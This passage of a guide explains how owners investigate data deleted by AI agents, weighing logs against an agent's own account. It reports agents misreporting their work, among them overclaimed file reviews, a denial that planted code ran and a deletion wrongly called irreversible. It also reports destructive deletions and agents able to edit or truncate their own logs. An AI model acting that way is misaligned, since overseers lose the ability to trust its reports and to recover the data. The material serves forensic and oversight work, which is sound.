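| Someone deleted files on the company's own server | No, unless the company also kept a copy with a provider |

An owner who has lost a disk or database should contact the provider immediately, because the storage system may soon reuse the space. The request should include the resource's identifier, the time of the deletion and any log entry for a past backup. The owner should also ask the provider's staff to look for copies that don't appear in the owner's account.

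A provider's copies can't protect a customer from every mistake the provider makes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google deleted the systems of a fund that managed $124 billion. The fund kept copies in more than one Google region, but that didn't stop the deletion, and it relied on a backup with another company. In May 2026, Google blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline and left its customers dependent on a company they had no contract with.

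Successful recoveries that make the news are unrepresentative. Crane complained publicly to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, and the post drew wide press coverage. alexeyondata already had a contact at AWS and could pay for faster support. Most customers in trouble write to a support forum that few people read. pernorrgren, who had never set up backups, found every main table empty on 3 September 2026 and asked in *Volume data loss* whether Railway had a copy that didn't appear in the dashboard.

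But the way the data was lost, rather than publicity, may explain the difference. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both lost data through their providers' control planes, where recovery is easiest, whereas docrocket-mad and pernorrgren lost the contents of working volumes. Separating the two explanations would require a provider's figures for all restore requests, including those that fail.

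## When the records and the agent's account disagree

Suppose the shop's agent reports deleting 14 test entries, but the write-ahead log lists 914 deleted rows. The usual advice is to believe the log, which is right if four premises hold:

1. Something other than the agent produced the record.
2. The record covers the change in question.
3. Nobody has altered it since.
4. The investigator has read it correctly.

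If one of them fails, the agent isn't automatically right. The record may just leave the question open.

### Who produced the record

Agents' reports often differ from records that the agents didn't write. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked their reports against the logged tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80.4% of those runs, the report claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files.

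The experiments in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* used a file system monitor that ran outside the agent's environment. The planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 49 of those 62, the agent didn't mention the security problem in its final report, and in three trials it denied that the code had run. In one of those three, the monitor had logged 19 runs.

However, some records are less independent of the agent than they look. An agent writes its own commit messages and can write to any log file its code creates. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) similarly criticizes ordinary audit logs because the party under investigation often writes and stores them. A log of attempted actions also doesn't prove that they worked. In tests described in *Claim Laundering* (2026), an agent's clicks on product options stayed in its log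 although the web page showed the options unselected.

When a record conflicts with the agent's account, it helps to check whether the agent or the system produced each field. For example, an agent may write a commit's message while Git determines which files changed, and the database counts the rows affected by a DELETE command that the agent wrote. Two records can also share a source. If a provider's dashboard and email alerts both draw on the control plane's database, their agreement adds little evidence.

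### Whether the record covers the change

A genuine record can be out of date, as the state file was in the DataTalks.Club deletion. PostgreSQL keeps an estimate of each table's row count for planning queries, and just after the shop's original DELETE, the estimate for the customer table could still be 12,000. An agent that relied on it would wrongly report that the customer rows were still there.

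A missing entry is harder to interpret, because an agent can call tools and edit files without leaving a trace in the chat log. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) gives this as a reason to doubt some claims that an agent skipped a task.

An investigator can test a log's coverage by looking for events known to have happened. If the log contains known customer signups at 14:31 and 14:33, it was probably working at 14:32. The investigator can then delete a row in a test database with the same settings to see whether the log records such deletions. If it does, the lack of a deletion entry at 14:32 is good evidence that no such deletion happened then. Otherwise, the investigator can't tell from the log whether one did.

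Some log entries also arrive late. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detectors handle time, explains that a late entry can leave a positive finding intact but overturn a count or a claim that something is absent. Once an investigator has proof that the agent deleted customer 4,017, later entries won't change that, but the claim that the agent deleted only 14 rows needs a complete log.

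### Whether anyone has altered it

Agents can delete or edit logs, but security research often doesn't account for this. Heinzl and Nissl checked 38 papers on intrusion detection and found that 28 either trusted the stored evidence or put tampering outside their scope. None specified which conclusions would still hold if someone had deleted, delayed or forged records.

The simplest protection is to send each log entry immediately to another machine where the agent has no permissions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* recommends central log servers for this purpose.

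A hash chain makes tampering detectable. For each entry eₙ, the software calculates a hash that also depends on the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

If someone alters entry 2, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one, as in a Git history. But an agent that can write to the whole file could recalculate every hash, or cut off the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. The owner therefore needs to copy the latest hash regularly to a place the agent can't change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that puts these copies on a blockchain, though a small shop could email them to itself from an account the agent can't use.

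Bellare and Yee proposed another protection, called forward integrity, in 1997. The logger authenticates each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it by a calculation that is impractical to reverse, and erases the old key. An agent that takes over the machine at 15:00 can find the current key but not the earlier one used at 14:32, so it can't convincingly rewrite the 14:32 entry.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds in tests. But a hash chain can't restore a deleted entry, and it protects false entries as well as true ones. *NovaFabric* (2026) notes that many of these systems cover only part of the problem, such as individual high-risk actions.

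Comparing two logs can reveal that one was edited, even without a hash chain. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. OpenClaw gives each tool call an identifier and records it in both the conversation transcript and a separate runtime log. A call that is in the runtime log but missing from the transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript. A call that is only in the transcript is usually not a sign of tampering, because OpenClaw deletes runtime logs after 24 hours.

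### Whether the investigator has read it correctly

People can misread an accurate log, for example by mistaking UTC for local time or counting a DELETE that the database later rolled back. Some fields are unclear even to careful readers. GitHub marks events caused by AI agents in its audit log and can link them to an agent session. But *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) found no definition of another field, `actor_is_bot`, so people outside GitHub can't be sure what it covers.

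These mistakes are a reason to check an interpretation of the log, not to prefer the agent's account. A second person can find the error by reading the same log lines, whereas asking the agent again may produce a different answer. NIST recommends considering every plausible explanation and methodically trying to prove or disprove each one. If an AI model reads the log, it should cite the exact lines so a person can check them.

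### Matching an action to the agent

Shared credentials, such as a `shop_admin` login that both the website and the agent use, often make it hard to tell who made a change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

An investigator can often still identify the agent by following one action through several logs:

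| Record | Details to match | What the match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's tool-call log | Tool-call identifier, command and time | The agent requested the action |
| Database server log | User name, network address, port and process number | Which connection carried the command |
| Write-ahead log | Transaction number, commit time and number of rows | The change took effect |
| Provider's API log | Request identifier, access key and network address | The request reached the provider |

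Matching the agent's connection to a transaction is often the least certain step, because the investigator can match them only by time and number of rows. If one transaction deleted 914 rows while the agent's connection was the only one open, there is little doubt that the transaction came from that connection. There is more doubt if the website was deleting expired accounts at the same time.

It helps to label each link between an action and a change by how certain it is. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an AI research assistant that does this for the files it produces. If a tool names the file it is working on, the software labels the link between them "observed". If the software can't tell which step changed a file, it marks the link as uncertain.

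Even a message under an agent's name may not have been written by that agent. Wang and colleagues found 25 failed runs in which a content filter stopped the coordinating agent and the scaffolding then printed a final answer that no agent wrote. The people who labelled these runs blamed one of the other agents for 21 of the failures.

Giving the agent its own credentials avoids much of this work. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that identify both the agent and the person it is acting for, so that each log entry can record both. Like most of these protections, the credentials have to be in place before the damage occurs.

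### A timeline with one wrong clock

Suppose the agent runs a script, `cleanup.py`, from the owner's laptop. The script prints only "done", and the owner then finds 914 rows missing. The agent says they were already gone when the script started. The owner puts the entries from three logs in order of the times shown:

| Time shown | Log | Event | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:31:05 | Provider | Request r-81 to list backups | 14:31:05 |
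| 14:32:07 | Database | Commit of a transaction that deleted 914 rows | 14:32:07 |
| 14:33:05 | Agent | Request r-81 to list backups | 14:31:05 |
| 14:33:20 | Provider | Request r-94 to list backups | 14:33:20 |
| 14:34:05 | Agent | `cleanup.py` starts | 14:32:05 |
| 14:34:09 | Agent | `cleanup.py` ends | 14:32:09 |
| 14:35:20 | Agent | Request r-94 to list backups | 14:33:20 |

The laptop's clock is two minutes fast. The laptop's log shows the agent sending request r-81 at 14:33:05, but the provider's log shows it arriving at 14:31:05. Request r-94 gives the same difference, so the clock probably didn't change between the two requests. The uncorrected times seem to support the agent, because the rows disappear almost two minutes before the script starts. Subtracting two minutes from the laptop's times puts the script's start just before the rows disappear. If the differences had been 120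 and 45 seconds, someone or something would have adjusted the clock between the requests, and the owner couldn't simply subtract two minutes.

After the correction, the deletion falls within the four seconds when the script was running. This is strong evidence against the agent's account, although the agent may have reached its conclusion honestly by reading the same uncorrected times.

Small clock errors remain even after the correction. Under Heinzl and Nissl's rule, the order of two events is certain only if the gap between them is larger than the possible errors of both clocks added together. Suppose the laptop's corrected times could be wrong by 1 second and the database's by half a second. The corrected times put the script's start 2 seconds before the deletion, which is more than 1.5 seconds, so the script certainly started first, though a gap of 1 second would have left the order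 uncertain.

A constant clock error doesn't affect the order of events within a single log, but clocks on different machines can differ widely. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% of the clocks were within 10 seconds of the correct time.

Based on the timeline, the script is the most likely cause of the deletion, but another program could have deleted the rows in the same four seconds. The owner should read the script and check whether the deletion came from the laptop's network address.

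### Separating the claims in a confession

An agent might write, "I panicked and permanently deleted all 12,000 customers." That sentence contains several claims, which need different tests:

| Kind of claim | Useful test | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An event happened | A commit in the write-ahead log, or a completed request in the provider's log | A tool call whose result nobody checked |
| Its extent | Comparing an earlier copy with the damaged data, row by row | The number of rows left after other people's changes |
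| Its author | Matching tool calls, connections and credentials | A user name that several programs share |
| Recoverability | A trial restore to a separate place | An empty list of backups |
| Motive | None in storage records | The agent's explanation |

An investigator may be able to confirm the deletion, correct the number the agent gave and reject its claim that the deletion was permanent, without deciding whether the agent panicked. In its confession, the PocketOS agent also reported the deletion correctly but wrongly called it irreversible.

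### Why one successful restore is enough

Suppose there are n ways to recover the data, such as a snapshot, a backup or a copy held by the provider. Recovery is possible if any one of them works:

possible = r₁ or r₂ or … or rₙ

It is impossible only if every one of them fails:

impossible = not r₁ and not r₂ and … and not rₙ

One successful restore disproves a claim that recovery is impossible, as Lemkin's rollback did. A failed restore rules out at most one method, since the owner may have chosen the wrong restore point or lacked permission. The owner also may not know every method. AWS and Railway, for example, both held copies that their customers couldn't see.

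A successful restore disproves only claims about the data it recovered. If a backup from March restores the shop's older customer records, it disproves "nothing can be recovered" but not "this week's orders are lost". Data that can be recovered at 15:00 may be unrecoverable a week later, when the last old copy expires.

Sometimes the owner can be practically certain that data is gone, such as when it was stored only on an SSD that now returns zeros and was never backed up. To reach that conclusion, the owner has to know what happened to every copy, however many recovery attempts have failed.

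Wrongly believing that data is unrecoverable is usually worse than wrongly believing it can be recovered, because an owner who gives up may let the remaining copies expire. Trying a hopeless restore in a separate location wastes only a few hours. But false reassurance is also dangerous if it leads the owner to keep using a disk that holds deleted files. The safest response to either claim is to stop writing to the disk and check whether the data can be recovered.

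### Motive

A database stores the same changes whether an agent misunderstood an instruction, ignored it or meant to cause harm. The tool-call log can narrow the possibilities. If it shows that the agent listed the shop's backups before saying that none existed, the agent had received the correct information.

Even a false statement made soon after a correct tool result may be a mistake rather than a lie, because agents can overlook information in their input. Wang and colleagues found evidence against the agents' error in 68 of the 95 failed runs they examined, but the agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it.

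The agent's written reasoning isn't conclusive. Gruber and Hilgert explain that some companies provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, and that even visible reasoning can omit what influenced an answer. Running the agent again doesn't settle the disagreement, because it may act differently. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated a request for a reminder under the same conditions, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file.

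Smyth and colleagues avoid inferring intent by checking only whether an agent did the work it reported. That is usually enough for recovery, since the owner needs the same backup whatever the agent intended. Intent matters more when the owner decides whether to let the agent work on the shop's systems again.

### The order of work

Brezinski and Killalea's advice on security incidents is to collect evidence before analysing it. In Brezinski and Killalea (2002), *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, they also recommend starting with whatever will disappear soonest. For an agent's mistake, a sensible order is:

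1. **Stop writes.** Revoke the agent's access, and pause the website along with any jobs that discard old data, such as vacuums, TRIM and log clean-up. Leave the machine running for now, because shutting it down clears its memory.
2. **Preserve the damaged state.** Save the memory and the list of running programs if possible, then temporary files, then the disk. A snapshot may capture the whole disk in seconds.
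3. **Copy the logs and the conversation.** Start with those that expire first. OpenClaw's runtime logs last a day, and GitHub's record of Git events lasts a week. Note how far each machine's clock is from UTC, calculate a hash of each copy, and store the copies where the agent can't change them.
4. **Restore to a separate place.** Check the backup for corruption first.
5. **Compare.** Use the restored data and the preserved copy to identify the damage and any good changes made since.
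6. **Repair.** Change only what the agent damaged, and check the result before reopening.

The company that runs the agent may hold logs that the owner can't see. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete activity logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation needs more time, so the owner should ask for the logs early.

An agent can help with the comparison if it can access only a copy of the data. It shouldn't investigate the live system with the permissions it had when it caused the damage.

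### When recovery destroys evidence

A Replit rollback also rewinds the agent's conversation, so if the owner rolls back to 14:30, the agent's 14:40 message admitting the deletion disappears. The agent may then accurately report that it has no record of a deletion.

Replit lets users who have rolled back too far roll forward to a later checkpoint. But they can return only to a state that Replit saved, and anything the agent wrote after the last checkpoint may not have been saved. Once the owner makes new changes, the later checkpoints also move to an alternate branch of the project's history. Copying the conversation to another computer before rolling back takes a minute and avoids the problem.

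Production databases can't roll forward after a point-in-time restore. Restoring a daily backup doesn't delete the current data, but Replit says recovering that data requires help from its support staff. The owner should export the damaged tables before either kind of restore.

Restarting an agent can also remove evidence. OpenClaw checks for old logs when it starts, so restarting it two days after an incident can delete the incident day's runtime log. According to NIST, even turning on extra logging can alter evidence, so investigators should record when they turned it on.

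Brezinski and Killalea observed in 2002 that resetting a computer to a known state had become much easier, while saving evidence had not. One-click rollbacks have probably widened that gap.

### The cost of staying offline

Customers may be unable to use the service while investigators collect evidence. NIST acknowledges that taking a critical system offline for several hours to copy its disks can be expensive. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises organisations to balance a quick recovery against a more thorough investigation.

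The owner can save the evidence, restore the data, reopen, and then continue investigating on the saved copies. Saving evidence is usually much faster than analysing it. If the shop earns $200 an hour, spending 20 minutes on a snapshot and copies of the logs costs about $67, while staying closed for a six-hour analysis would cost $1,200.

The choice is harder when copying is slow. Without snapshots, copying a 4-terabyte disk at 200 megabytes per second takes about five and a half hours. The owner might then copy only the database's files and the logs, accepting that deleted files elsewhere on the disk may become unrecoverable. A clinic that needs its patient records immediately might save only the logs and the conversation with the agent before restoring.

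Reopening too soon can also create extra work, as PocketOS found when it had to merge two sets of bookings. A read-only website is sometimes a good compromise, since customers can look things up without making changes that the owner will have to merge.

Most owners don't need the formal procedures a court might expect, such as a signed list of everyone who has handled the evidence. But an insurance claim or a customer dispute may arise months later, and NIST recommends preserving the evidence by default when the need is unclear.
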